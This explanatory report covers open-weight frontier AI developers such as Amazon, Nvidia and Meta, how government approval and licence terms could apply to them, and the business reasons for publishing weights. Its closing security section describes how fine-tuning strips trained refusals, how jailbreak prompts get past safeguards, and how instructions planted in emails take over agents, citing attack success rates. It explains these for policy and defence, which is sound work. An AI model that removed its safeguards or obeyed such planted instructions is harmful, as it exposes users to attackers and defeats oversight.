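# Open-weight developers at the AI frontier, and how release rules could apply to them

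## Open weights, frontier models and two meanings of licensing

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download and run. Its developer publishes the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot. Large American companies, including Nvidia, Meta and Amazon, also publish weights. The best-known AI systems, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, are hosted models. They run on servers that the developer or a partner controls, and users send text and get text back. People also call them closed models because their weights stay private.

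Governments are working out how to test, approve or restrict frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Many safety measures for these models depend on the developer being able to monitor how people use them and shut them off if something goes wrong. The developer can do neither with open weights, so a rule that works for Claude or GPT may do little for a model anyone can download.

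"Frontier" is a vague word for a statute, so laws usually replace it with a threshold of training compute. This is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written as a power of ten such as 10^26. A developer can count operations before anyone has tested the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) instead defines an open-weight model as frontier if its abilities in risky fields, such as hacking or biology, approach or match the best available. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, a company that publishes open-weight models, wrote the framework together.

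### What a copy of the weights allows

A language model turns text into numbers, then uses a long series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for each word fragment, or token, that could come next. The program that carries out these steps is fairly short, and free versions exist. The weights are the values the program multiplies by. Training sets them by adjusting them slightly, over and over, until the predictions get better, which takes an enormous amount of computing. Someone who has the weights can use the trained model without paying for the training.

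Ergo, which Amazon (2026) released on 1 December 2026 for programming and multi-step office work, shows how large open-weight models can be. According to Business Today's *Amazon releases Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter AI model*, it has 1.1 trillion weights (also called parameters) and uses about 55 billion of them to process each token. At one byte each, the weights take up about 1.1 terabytes. They are free to download, but a company that wants to run Ergo itself needs several data-centre chips just to hold it in memory, and Amazon has not said what hardware is required.

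A person with that file and enough hardware can run the model without an account or an internet connection, and nobody else sees what goes in or comes out. Amazon makes a selling point of this privacy. A business that uses an outside AI provider sends it prompts, code and data from which the provider could learn, while a local copy keeps all of that in-house. The holder of a copy can also fine-tune it, which means training the finished model further to change its behaviour, at a small fraction of the original cost. Researchers can study the model's internals. Some work on how models reach their answers needs the weights themselves, as Tse and colleagues note, and can't be done through a text-in, text-out connection. The holder can also keep using the same version for years or pass it to someone else.

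Fine-tuning can change a model's safeguards as well as its skills. If the developer trained the model to refuse certain requests, anyone who has the weights can try to train it to comply.

A customer of a hosted model has much less freedom. The developer can keep logs, filter requests, close the account, and change or withdraw the model overnight. Some developers sell fine-tuning of hosted models, but they run it on their own servers and can refuse a job.

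Many people also use open-weight models through somebody else's servers. Artificial Analysis' *Amazon Bedrock*, a comparison by a company that tests AI models independently, listed 83 models on Amazon's cloud service in mid-November 2026, 39 of them open-weight. Renting Ergo there is much like renting Claude, except that the Ergo customer can leave and run an identical model elsewhere. A small organisation may not be able to use that freedom. Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, writes in a foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) that a system can have an open licence and still be out of most people's reach, because they lack the data, computers and expertise needed to run it well. The same obstacle slows down abuse. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mostly from well-resourced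 actors, since serving and fine-tuning them takes a lot of computing and skill.

### Open-weight and open-source

Journalists and companies often call any downloadable model "open source". The term is wrong for most of these models, because their developers withhold the training data and training code.

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. To meet it, a developer must let people study, modify and share the system, and use it for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must also supply what a skilled person needs to make real changes: the weights, the full code for training and running the system, and a description of the training data detailed enough to build a substantially equivalent system. The data can stay private where the developer cannot lawfully share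 it. Critics from the free-software world called this too lenient, arguing that nobody can fully study a model without its data.

The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework grades releases instead. Its lowest class, Open Model, covers the weights, the architecture and basic documentation, all under open licences. Open Tooling adds the code for training, testing and running the model. Open Science, the top class, adds the training data and a full research paper. Tse and colleagues describe both this framework and the Open Source Initiative's definition as treating openness as a spectrum. That description fits the framework better than the definition, which a system either meets or fails. Stinckwich and colleagues, who studied what it would take for an AI system to count as a public good, recommend the framework as the reference standard.

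Two American models show how much open-weight releases vary. Ergo's licence lets companies modify the model and sell products built on it, provided they follow Amazon's acceptable-use policy. That condition alone keeps Ergo outside the Open Source Initiative's definition, which allows no limits on what a model is used for. Nvidia went much further with Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with 550 billion weights. The newsletter article *Nvidia’s Nemotron Goes Big* describes how Nvidia published the weights, the training data, the training recipes and the simulated environments in which the model practised tasks, all under a permissive licence called OpenMDW.

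Artificial Analysis scores openness in two parts. A model can earn up to 6 points for availability, which covers access to the weights and the licence terms, and up to 12 for transparency about data, methods and code. A developer that earned full marks for availability but disclosed nothing else would therefore get a third of the 18 points.

For rules about release, the weights are the part that matters. Published data and code help outsiders check a developer's claims or repeat its work, but control over the model depends on who has the weights. Tse and colleagues therefore treat publishing the weights alone as an open release.

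### Licence terms and government approval

"Licensing" has two meanings in this debate, and they run in opposite directions.

Licence terms are private conditions that a developer attaches to the use of its weights, such as Amazon's acceptable-use policy. The company grants permission to whoever downloads the model, and no public authority takes part. If a user breaks the terms, the company has to detect the breach and go to court, and detection is the harder task when the model runs on private machines.

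Government approval is permission that a developer needs before it trains or releases a model. A public authority, or a tester licensed by that authority, grants the approval, and a developer that goes ahead without it breaks the law. Lawmakers mean this kind of permission when they argue about "licensing AI". Ergo can have a free commercial licence whether or not any authority has examined it, and government approval of a model would not give anyone the right to copy it.

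The two kinds of licensing sometimes interact. The European Union's AI Act, for example, lightens some duties for models released under a free and open-source licence, so the private terms a company chooses can affect its legal duties. Some proposals add a third kind of licence. The state would license independent verifiers, outside bodies that check developers' safety claims, and a developer would need a verifier's approval where it might otherwise need a ministry's.

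### Kinds of public rule, from mild to strict

Public rules for AI developers differ mainly in what a developer must do before it may go ahead and in who can stop it. Other industries have equivalents of each kind of rule.

1. Disclosure. The developer must publish or file information, such as its safety policy, its test results or reports of serious incidents. The authority does not judge whether the model is safe enough. The offence lies in saying nothing or in saying something false, as with the prospectus a company issues when it sells shares to the public.
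2. Mandatory testing. The developer must run certain tests, or let outsiders run them, but needs nobody's permission afterwards. American carmakers work roughly like this: they certify for themselves that a car meets federal safety standards, and then they sell it.
3. Approval before release. An authority or a licensed verifier must agree before the model reaches users. In the European Union a new type of car needs such approval, and almost everywhere a new medicine does.
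4. Approval before training. The developer needs permission before the large computing run begins, much as the builder of a nuclear reactor in the United States has traditionally needed a construction permit before starting work.

A single law can combine several of these, and voluntary promises by companies sit below all of them.

An authority knows more about a model if it decides before release rather than before training, because testers can measure what the finished model does. Before training, the authority has to rely on the planned training compute, the security of the data centre, and the developer's record and plans. But requiring approval before training lets the authority act before dangerous weights exist for anyone to steal or leak.

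Governments can also act after release by ordering a developer to fix a model or take it off the market. This power is strong when the model is hosted, which makes a mild initial rule easier to accept because the authority can still intervene later. The authority can hardly do this after an open-weight release.

### A release that nobody can take back

A developer can open a hosted model at any time by publishing its weights, but cannot close it again afterwards. Tse and colleagues call open-weight releases "one-directional" and treat this as a defining feature of managing their risks.

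Suppose someone discovers, a month after release, that a model gives reliable help with a dangerous task. The developer of a hosted model can block the topic within hours, search its logs for people who have already asked, suspend their accounts and replace the model with a retrained version for every user. The developer of an open-weight model can delete the file from its page and publish a corrected one, but everyone who downloaded the old file still has it, and those who wanted it for the dangerous task have no reason to update. Withdrawing the licence gives the developer a legal claim against anyone it can identify, but doesn't stop the file from working.

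In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted the files for anyone to download. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies kept circulating. A leak or theft can therefore make a hosted or restricted model permanently public too, so a developer that keeps its weights private can choose whether to release them only as long as its security holds.

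This is a reason for caution even if open models are no worse than closed ones. A developer that waits three months and finds no problem can still publish, but one that publishes at once and then finds a problem has no comparable remedy. Tse and colleagues conclude that open-weight developers should set the warning levels in their pre-release tests more conservatively. However, waiting also prevents outside research and competition during those months, and that time cannot be recovered either. The argument is also weak for a model that can do nothing dangerous, or nothing that an older free model could not already do. It becomes stronger as models become more capable, so it matters how close open models have come to the frontier.

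### Where open models stand

Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into one Intelligence Index, with a quarter of the weight each on office-type knowledge work, programming, science and general ability. These were the scores of some leading closed and open-weight models in late November 2026, from Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*:

| Model | Developer | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
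| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | closed | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | closed | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | closed | 61 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | closed | 59 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | open | 46 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | open | 31 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | open | 25 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | open | 12 |

Claude Fable 5.2 still led in early December, according to Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*.

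Part of the 19-point gap between Fable 5.2 and Kimi comes from how the index measures models. Until late October, the best open model trailed the leader by 3 points. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index, the gap widened to 12 points, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, an article on a Chinese technology site. For the first time, 60% of the weight rested on private questions or hidden answers, which developers cannot train on. The article interprets the result as a correction of inflated scores. That may well be right, but the same revision also gave much more weight to long practical tasks, and open models may simply be weaker at those. The change in total scores is not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

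The gap's growth from 12 points to 19 is easier to interpret because it happened within about a month, while Kimi's score stayed at 46 and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released stronger models.

An average also hides a good deal of variation between tests. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported in the same season that the gap had narrowed, citing a financial research test on which Kimi beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In October, Kimi also had the highest score of any model, 67%, on one of the index's own programming tests. But on a set of very hard academic questions, it scored 37% to Claude Opus 5.5's 68%. A regulator worried about hacking or biological weapons would want scores in those fields, which the index is not designed to provide.

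Ergo arrived after the November leaderboard, and its results so far are just as uneven. It scored 70.0 on an independent leaderboard's run of a test of automated business workflows that forms part of the index, slightly above Claude Opus 5.5 and slightly below Kimi. In Amazon's own runs, it scored 21.3 on scientific research tasks, against 35.7 for Kimi and 67.9 for GPT-6 Astra. Amazon also tested the models on private tasks from its own businesses. Ergo scored 65.4 on these, ahead of every other open-weight model in the comparison and of GPT-5.5, from OpenAI's previous generation (55.3), but well short of Opus 5.5 (85.3). Amazon calls Ergo a frontier model. On these figures, it is near the frontier on office tasks but far behind it on scientific research.

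## Why a company that gives its models away would compete at the frontier

Amazon paid to train Ergo, which its competitors can now download for free. Nvidia gives away Nemotron, and Meta spent years giving away its Llama models. OpenAI and Anthropic could not easily do this with their best models, because they make their money mainly by selling access to them. Nvidia makes its money mainly from chips, Amazon from retail and renting out computers, and Meta from advertising. Whether a free model makes business sense for these three companies depends on how much its use increases those sales.

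### Free models and paid computers

Economists call two products complements when a lower price for one makes people buy more of the other. Cheaper flights, for example, lead people to book more hotel rooms. A model and the computers that run it are complements, so a company that sells the computers gains sales when the model is free.

Ergo's price shows how this works. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, Ergo costs $1 per million tokens read and $3 per million tokens written, according to Anews. If an agent, a model that works through many steps on its own, reads two million tokens and writes 200,000 while fixing a software fault, the job costs $2.60. PYMNTS's *Amazon Enters the Open Model Race With Ergo* puts Ergo at a tenth of the price of the closed models it trails, so the same job on one of those would cost about $26. A company that values the repair at $10 would pay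 for it at Ergo's price but not at the closed model's, so the cheaper model creates a sale of computing time that would not otherwise have happened.

Training a model takes a lot of computing once, but customers run a successful model continuously for as long as it stays useful. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) makes this point to shareholders and follows it with a section headed "Open Models Power the Ecosystem". Fortune (2026) drew the same connection when Nvidia and other companies published an open letter in favour of open weights in July, writing that wider use of open models could raise chip sales.

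Giving a model away helps its developer only if the model is good. Open-weight models are free to download, so a developer cannot make up for a weaker one by cutting its price. Small differences in reliability also compound over a long task. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it finishes a 50-step task without a mistake about 60% of the time. At 97%, it does so only 22% of the time. Real agents catch some of their own errors, so the true gap is smaller, but a slightly worse model can still be useless for the long jobs that use the most computing.

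Ergo need not be the best model in the world, though. A customer who can easily check results, for instance by running a program's tests, can let Ergo fail and retry several times for the price of one attempt by a closed model. Customers with no way to check the results will probably pay for the better model.

The complement argument explains why Nvidia likes open models in general, but it does not by itself explain why Nvidia pays to make its own, Nemotron. Chinese companies already publish strong models for free, and people run them on Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia would benefit from open models even if it trained none itself.

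### Closed labs as customers and suppliers

One such reason is that Nvidia sells to a small number of very large buyers. Hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run the biggest data centres, accounted for $60.1 billion, or 56%, of its data-centre sales in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to figures in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Some of these buyers design their own chips. When an analyst asked whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to defend its share against them, Colette Kress, its finance chief, largely avoided the question.

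Nvidia also has close financial ties to OpenAI, a closed lab. It took a $30 billion stake in early 2026, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). In August it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion in lease payments for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio. CNA's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* also reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, expects OpenAI to spend about $600 billion on Nvidia computing capacity through 2030.

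If a few labs own every model worth using, those labs and their cloud partners will decide which chips AI runs on. Publishing weights spreads that decision among many more buyers. *엔비디아, '1조 파라미터' 네모트론4 AI 모델 개발* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, explains that businesses that could never train a large model can adapt a published one, and that they then need chips to tune and run it.

Nvidia's customer base is already widening. Sales to AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises nearly tripled in the year to October, while sales to hyperscalers grew by 71%. It is hard to say how much open models contributed, because AI clouds also rent their chips to closed labs.

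Amazon has the opposite problem, since Anthropic is its supplier as well as its customer. Customers come to Bedrock partly for Claude, which Amazon does not own or control. Axios' *Amazon debuts Nova Forge and next-gen chips* (2025) described Amazon as trying to become more than a cheap place to run other companies' models. With a strong model of its own, Amazon has something to offer customers if Anthropic raises its prices or favours another cloud. This helps Amazon negotiate only if customers would accept the substitute, so a weak model would be nearly useless.

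### Customers who want control

Some businesses want more control over their data and the models they depend on. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, told Axios that customers kept asking for a frontier model that "actually just understands my data". Amazon responded in December 2025 with Nova Forge, a service that lets companies add their own data at several stages of a model's training. With Ergo, a customer can also take the model and run it elsewhere.

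Many customers will rent an open-weight model from Amazon even though they could run it themselves. Business Standard reports that Amazon promises Bedrock stores no prompts or outputs and that Amazon's staff have no access to them, so a hosted service can meet part of the demand for privacy. Open weights also protect customers from the supplier, because they can run the same model elsewhere if the price rises or the terms change. A closed developer could match Amazon's privacy promises, but it could not offer that option without publishing its weights.

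Chinese open models offer the same freedom, and AWS rents out several of them, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. But some American customers are wary. Peter DeSantis, who leads Amazon's model development, told CNBC that AWS customers wanted American open-weight models because they were unsure how secure foreign ones were, how governments would regulate them and whether access would continue. In November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended restricting new uses of Chinese open-weight models in sensitive systems unless safeguards were in place and had been independently evaluated.

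This makes the competition easier for an American developer. A customer that has ruled out Kimi may be happy with an American model that scores well below it, such as Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small. But that customer can also rent Claude or GPT, so the American open model still has to be close enough to them that control over the weights and a lower price make up for the gap.

The size of this market is unclear. Garman and DeSantis are describing their own customers and have something to sell. The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* reported in March 2026 that Western industry had not broadly adopted Chinese open models and was leaning towards closed ones, while the commission's November report described growing adoption in the United States. Both can be true if use grew from a low base, but neither is evidence that many companies would pay to run a large model themselves.

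Nvidia has another reason to worry about Chinese models. The Decoder also mentioned reports that DeepSeek had trained a new model entirely on chips from Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese competitor. If Chinese developers tune their models for Huawei's chips, those models will help Nvidia less, and Nvidia cannot count on getting its complement for free, which explains much of what the complement argument left unexplained.

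### Developers, standards and rules

Programmers tend to keep using the tools they know. Most AI software that runs on Nvidia's chips uses CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and a company that has built its products on CUDA has to redo and retest some of that work if it moves to other chips. Nvidia can release a model that already runs well on its chips, along with the training recipes, so that developers start on its chips and stay. It is less likely to keep developers who start with another company's model. A developer choosing a model to build a product on also has to guess which model family will still be competitive in two years, which favours a company that keeps releasing strong models.

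In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the site where developers publish and download most open-weight models, for $12.93 billion. Huang (2026) wrote in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the site had more than 18 million users and 3 million models. He promised that it would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would need Nvidia's hardware to use it. The deal should close in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve, according to Eastern Eye's *Nvidia is spending $12.9bn on Hugging Face*.

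The promise limits what Nvidia can do with the site, but Nvidia could benefit from the purchase even if it keeps the promise. Nvidia sells most AI chips, so it gains from almost anything that makes open models easier to use. It could also make sure new features work on its own chips first without shutting anyone else out.

Companies with widely used models also have some influence over how others evaluate them. On 1 December, NVIDIA introduced Model Risk Bench, a set of tests for businesses to assess models before using them, with contributions from Microsoft and others. The tests cover areas including data protection, cybersecurity and bias. Artificial Analysis has aligned its safety index with the accompanying list of risks. A company that helps write such a list influences what buyers test for, and perhaps later what regulators ask for. So far, the list seems to reflect the concerns of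 corporate software buyers more than those of governments worried about biological weapons.

A company can also gain political influence by competing at the frontier. Huang has urged Congress and President Trump to support American open-weight developers. When Huang left the chief executive's job for 11 days in November, the White House backed a return because it saw Huang as an important voice for open weights, according to Mint, which cites Reuters. A government is more likely to listen to a company that can supply an American replacement for Kimi than to one that can only object to a proposed rule.

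### Nvidia's bet on Nemotron

Nvidia started the Nemotron series in 2023, and the early models were used mostly for research. Nemotron 3 Super, released in March 2026, was meant for products. According to The Decoder, it narrowly beat OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS and roughly matched one of Anthropic's small models, but did worse than a Chinese Qwen model of about the same size. The much larger Nemotron 3 Ultra followed in June. It scored 12 on the November index, still far behind Kimi's 46.

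By August Nvidia was planning Nemotron 4, whose largest version was to have about a trillion weights, as BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026) reported. Nvidia aimed to match the best open models, according to 박, rather than overtake the strongest closed ones. That fits a company that wants its customers to have a good free model and would rather not take business from OpenAI.

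The same report said a release was possible by late autumn, but final training had not begun. On 1 December, NVIDIA announced that the first of the family, Nemotron 4 Super, would come out in early 2027. The company says Super generates tokens five times faster than comparable models. Nemotron 4 Ultra, the version for the hardest tasks, will come later.

Nvidia shares the cost of developing Nemotron with a coalition of other companies. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* lists Mistral, Perplexity and Naver among them. Another partner, Prime Intellect, supplied 300,000 simulated environments for training. The partners save Nvidia some work and have a stake in the model's success.

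Nvidia's budget for Nemotron's rented computing is probably well under $26 billion, though salaries and data are extra. In March, news outlets reported that Nvidia would spend $26 billion on open models over five years, citing a financial filing and interviews that executives gave to WIRED. But the filing, as quoted in *Wiki/Primary documents*, an online collection of excerpts from company documents, lists that sum as "multi-year cloud service agreement commitments" and does not mention open models in that line. These commitments are contracts to rent computing from cloud companies, with payments peaking at $6 billion a year. According to Peddie's *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27*, Kress later told investors that such agreements, together with leased data centres, support chip design and testing and self-driving software as well as open models.

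In November, Nvidia said it had committed more than $100 billion over five years to data-centre and cloud capacity for its own use, and that a growing share would go to training open models. This total covers a wider range of contracts than the earlier $26 billion, so the increase does not mean Nvidia has quadrupled its spending on Nemotron.

Nvidia would have spent part of that money even without planning to publish a model, because a chipmaker has to test its systems. Kari Briski, who runs Nvidia's work on open models, told WIRED that the company trains large models to stress-test its own systems and learn what the next generation of hardware needs.

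### How many extra chips would pay for it

Even if the whole $26 billion went to open models, Nvidia would not need to sell many more chips to get it back. Spread over five years, it comes to $5.2 billion a year. In its latest quarter, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion, so it kept about 56 cents of each dollar of sales. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion of that revenue, or about $430 billion a year at the same rate. To earn $5.2 billion a year at that margin, Nvidia would need about $9.2 billion in extra annual sales, or roughly 2% of its data-centre revenue.

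If the entire $100 billion went to open models instead, Nvidia would spend $20 billion a year and need about $35.5 billion of extra sales, or 8%.

The average profit margin makes this look slightly harder than it is. Nvidia pays its engineers and managers whether or not it sells one more chip, so an additional sale brings in more profit than the average margin suggests. The gross margin, which subtracts only the cost of making and delivering the product, is a better guide, and it was 74.8% in the same quarter.

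| Yearly spending on open models | Margin used | Extra yearly sales needed | Share of data-centre sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.2 billion | 56.4% (net) | $9.2 billion | 2.1% |
| $5.2 billion | 74.8% (gross) | $7.0 billion | 1.6% |
| $20 billion | 56.4% (net) | $35.5 billion | 8.2% |
| $20 billion | 74.8% (gross) | $26.7 billion | 6.2% |

Nvidia expects its gross margin to dip to 71–72% in the following quarter, which would barely change these results.

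A more serious difficulty is that only additional sales count. Many people who run Nemotron would otherwise have run Kimi, or rented a closed model, on Nvidia's chips. Suppose Nvidia would have sold three quarters of the chips running Nemotron anyway. Nemotron would then have to account for four times as many sales, or about $37 billion a year at the lower level of spending, which is 9% of the data-centre business. At spending of $20 billion a year, the figure would be $142 billion, a third of the business. The case for the smaller budget still holds under this assumption, but the case for the larger one starts to look doubtful.

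Kress said that customers want more than Nvidia can make, and while that lasts, extra demand from Nemotron mostly lengthens the queue. Open models are more useful to Nvidia as insurance against a fall in orders. It has promised its suppliers $390 billion for components and manufacturing capacity, of which $203 billion falls due in its 2028 financial year. If the big labs cut their orders or move to their own chips, Nvidia will need other buyers quickly. There are already some signs of weaker demand. Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, reported in December that prices for cloud AI computing had fallen by up to 40% at some providers, though perhaps only temporarily or in one part of the market.

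Nobody outside Nvidia could check whether its spending on Nemotron has paid off, because its data-centre sales grew by 110% in a year and an extra 2% would not be noticeable. Nvidia can therefore afford to be wrong about Nemotron, which may be enough to explain why it goes ahead.

### Amazon's bet on Ergo

Amazon makes an AI chip called Trainium, which competes with Nvidia's chips. New chips are hard to sell because developers have to adapt software that they wrote for Nvidia's. Customers who rent Ergo on Bedrock buy tokens and never deal with the chip, so Amazon has to adapt only its own model, and only once. Ergo produces more than 400 tokens a second on Trainium3, and a limited preview that adds a second specialised chip reaches 2,200.

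Amazon has organised itself around this link by putting DeSantis in charge of both its largest AI models and its chip development, according to a company memo it published. Moore (2026) reports in *AWS unveils Ergo, its US-made, open-weight AI model* that DeSantis admitted at Ergo's launch that the company had gone quiet for a while and had needed time to retool. Amazon now plans to train larger models.

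Amazon has also invested in developers of closed models. By the end of 2024 it had committed $8 billion to Anthropic, to be paid in stages, and in February 2026 it agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Anthropic also rents Trainium chips, and Amazon (2025) named it among the customers cutting their costs with them. If closed models keep their lead, these stakes gain value and Anthropic fills Amazon's data centres. If businesses move to open models, Ergo and the Chinese models on Bedrock can fill them. When a customer switches from Claude to Ergo, Amazon loses a little as a part-owner of Anthropic, but it keeps the full price of Ergo tokens and has to share the price of Claude tokens.

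For now, Ergo and Claude Opus 5.5 mostly suit different jobs. In Amazon's own tests on its private business tasks, Ergo finished 20 points behind Opus. A company would choose Ergo for large volumes of routine work where price matters more than top quality. That makes Ergo easier for Anthropic to tolerate, but it also limits how much bargaining power Amazon can get from the model.

### Reasons to stay out or close again

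A frontier model goes out of date quickly. In autumn 2026, the best closed model's lead over Kimi grew by seven points within about a month, so a company that wants to stay close has to keep paying for new training runs. A company that stops after one model loses most of the benefits, since developers and customers will move to better ones.

Giving the model away also lets other companies earn money from it, as Amazon regularly does with other developers' models. When OpenAI published its GPT-OSS models in August 2025, AWS offered them on Bedrock the same day, as Amazon's *OpenAI open weight models available today on AWS* shows. Another cloud can now do the same with Ergo, and it can charge less because it has no training costs to recover. How much the developer loses depends on what it sells. Nvidia has little reason to care who hosts Nemotron as long as the host uses Nvidia chips. Amazon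 loses the sale when a customer runs Ergo on a competitor's cloud, unless Amazon's own chips run the model fast or cheaply enough to win that customer back.

Building models also risks alienating Nvidia's customers. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Confirms Building AI Models That Compete With Its Own Biggest Customers* pointed out in March that Nvidia's models could compete with what OpenAI and Google sell to businesses. A buyer that sees its supplier as a rival has one more reason to design its own chips, which would cost Nvidia far more than Nemotron does. So far, the companies involved seem to tolerate such conflicts. In 2026, AWS agreed to install two million more Nvidia processors over the next two years and to expand its support for Nemotron, while selling Trainium and preparing Ergo.

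Safety duties become more expensive as models improve. A developer near the frontier has to test for dangerous abilities, and it may face legal duties or lawsuits over a model it can no longer withdraw. This matters more to a large company than to a start-up, because the large company has more money and reputation to lose.

The Nvidia calculation leaves out what may be the biggest cost of publishing a model, which is the money the company could have earned by selling access to it. This is close to nothing for a weak model but could be many billions of dollars a year for one as good as Claude. An open developer therefore has more reason to stop publishing its models as they improve.

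### Meta's partial retreat

Meta is the best available test of these arguments, because it was the largest Western open-weight developer and then changed course. It released Llama 2 for commercial use in July 2023. In July 2024 it published Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion weights and came close to the best closed models of the time. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, explained the reasons in a public letter that month. Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's closed model the way its phone apps depend on Apple. It expected outsiders to improve Llama and make it cheaper to run. Selling access to models was not its main business, so publishing them would cost it little revenue.

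But advertising is only a distant complement of a language model. A bank that ran Llama in its own data centre bought chips and electricity, but no advertisements on Instagram. The cloud companies that hosted Llama earned money from it directly, and court documents unsealed in 2025 showed that Meta took a share of revenue from some of them. But Meta's main return had to come from outsiders' improvements, recruiting and independence, all of which required Llama to stay the model that everyone built on.

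Llama 4 disappointed developers in April 2025, and Meta never released the largest version it had announced. By then many developers had moved to Chinese models. Meta spent heavily on new researchers and computing. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it published, because more powerful AI raised new safety concerns. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model.

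Meta has since published some weights again, including Muse Spark Open, which finished 40 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 on the November index. Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models* reports that Meta also signed the July letter in favour of open weights. A company can evidently support open models in public and release a modest one while withholding the model it most wants to use to compete.

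This roughly fits the complement argument. Of the three companies, Meta had the weakest link between other people's use of its model and its own sales, and it was the one that pulled back. But one case is not enough to confirm the argument. Meta may instead have closed Muse Spark because of the safety concerns Zuckerberg described, because its new research leaders preferred to, or because it wanted to earn back some of what it had spent.

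Nvidia and Amazon have stronger reasons to stay open than Meta had, since their sales rise more directly with the use of AI. But neither has yet faced as hard a choice as Meta did, because Ergo and Nemotron 3 would earn relatively little as closed products. Amazon is more likely than Nvidia to be tempted to keep a better model's weights private, because it already has a service through which it could sell access.

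## What publishing the weights changes for security

Lost revenue is one reason to stop publishing a model as it improves, and Zuckerberg gave safety as another. Developers worry about cases like the one Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which some customers had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts, reported them and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. It could do this partly because Claude runs on a system the company oversees, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A developer could not do the same for a copy of an open-weight model running on someone's own computer.

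### Which safeguards survive

Developers of hosted models use several safeguards at once, so that one can catch what another misses. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), for example, the company describes monitoring its models in most settings and holding some back until they meet its safety standards. Publication affects each kind of safeguard differently:

| Safeguard | On a hosted model | After publication |
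|---|---|---|
| User checks | The developer can verify customers and keep risky abilities for approved ones | Lost, since anyone can get the file |
| Monitoring | Staff and software look for abuse in what users send and receive | Lost for copies on private machines |
| Filters | A separate program blocks dangerous requests and answers | Optional, since whoever runs the copy can leave the filter out |
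| Account bans | The developer cuts off an abuser | Lost |
| Updates | A fix reaches every user at once | Voluntary for each user |
| Withdrawal | The developer switches the model off | Lost |
| Trained refusals | The model declines certain requests | Still present, but easy to remove |
| Gaps in knowledge | The model never learned the dangerous material | Still present, and harder to undo |

Most of these safeguards depend on the developer's servers, so they don't apply when someone runs the weights elsewhere. Only refusals and gaps in knowledge are built into the weights.

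Fine-tuning quickly removes a model's refusals, and researchers have had little success in preventing this. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues reviewed earlier attempts in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) and concluded that several hundred or fewer steps of further training consistently undid them. Most people lack the skill to do this, but as Tse and colleagues point out, one capable team can strip out the safeguards and publish the altered model for everyone else.

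Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, describe research in which people who fine-tuned models for harmless purposes damaged the safety training, often without standard tests detecting it. They also doubt that licence terms can do much to prevent misuse, since Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's models even though the licence prohibited it.

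Safeguards on hosted models also fail. Users find prompts that get around the models' refusals, and Tse and colleagues note that customers have overridden safety training through the fine-tuning services that some closed developers sell. But the developer of a hosted model can then fix the weakness.

Updates matter to honest users too. An agent that reads emails or web pages may follow instructions that an attacker has planted in them. Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI safety, measured how often attackers could take over models this way within 15 attempts. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports a rate of 94.3% for Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 2.3% for Google's hosted Gemini 4 Argon.

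Publication is probably not the main cause of that difference. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tried publicly known attacks of this kind on GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai, and none succeeded (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Good training evidently helps, but users of the Nvidia model stay exposed until they install a better version.

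### Marginal risk

Losing safeguards matters only if the model can do something dangerous that people could not do as easily before. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. An estimate of it depends on the comparison:

- Existing open models. If an older free model gives the same help, another one changes little.
- Hosted models. The new model may be no more capable than Claude, but Claude's developer can refuse, watch and ban.
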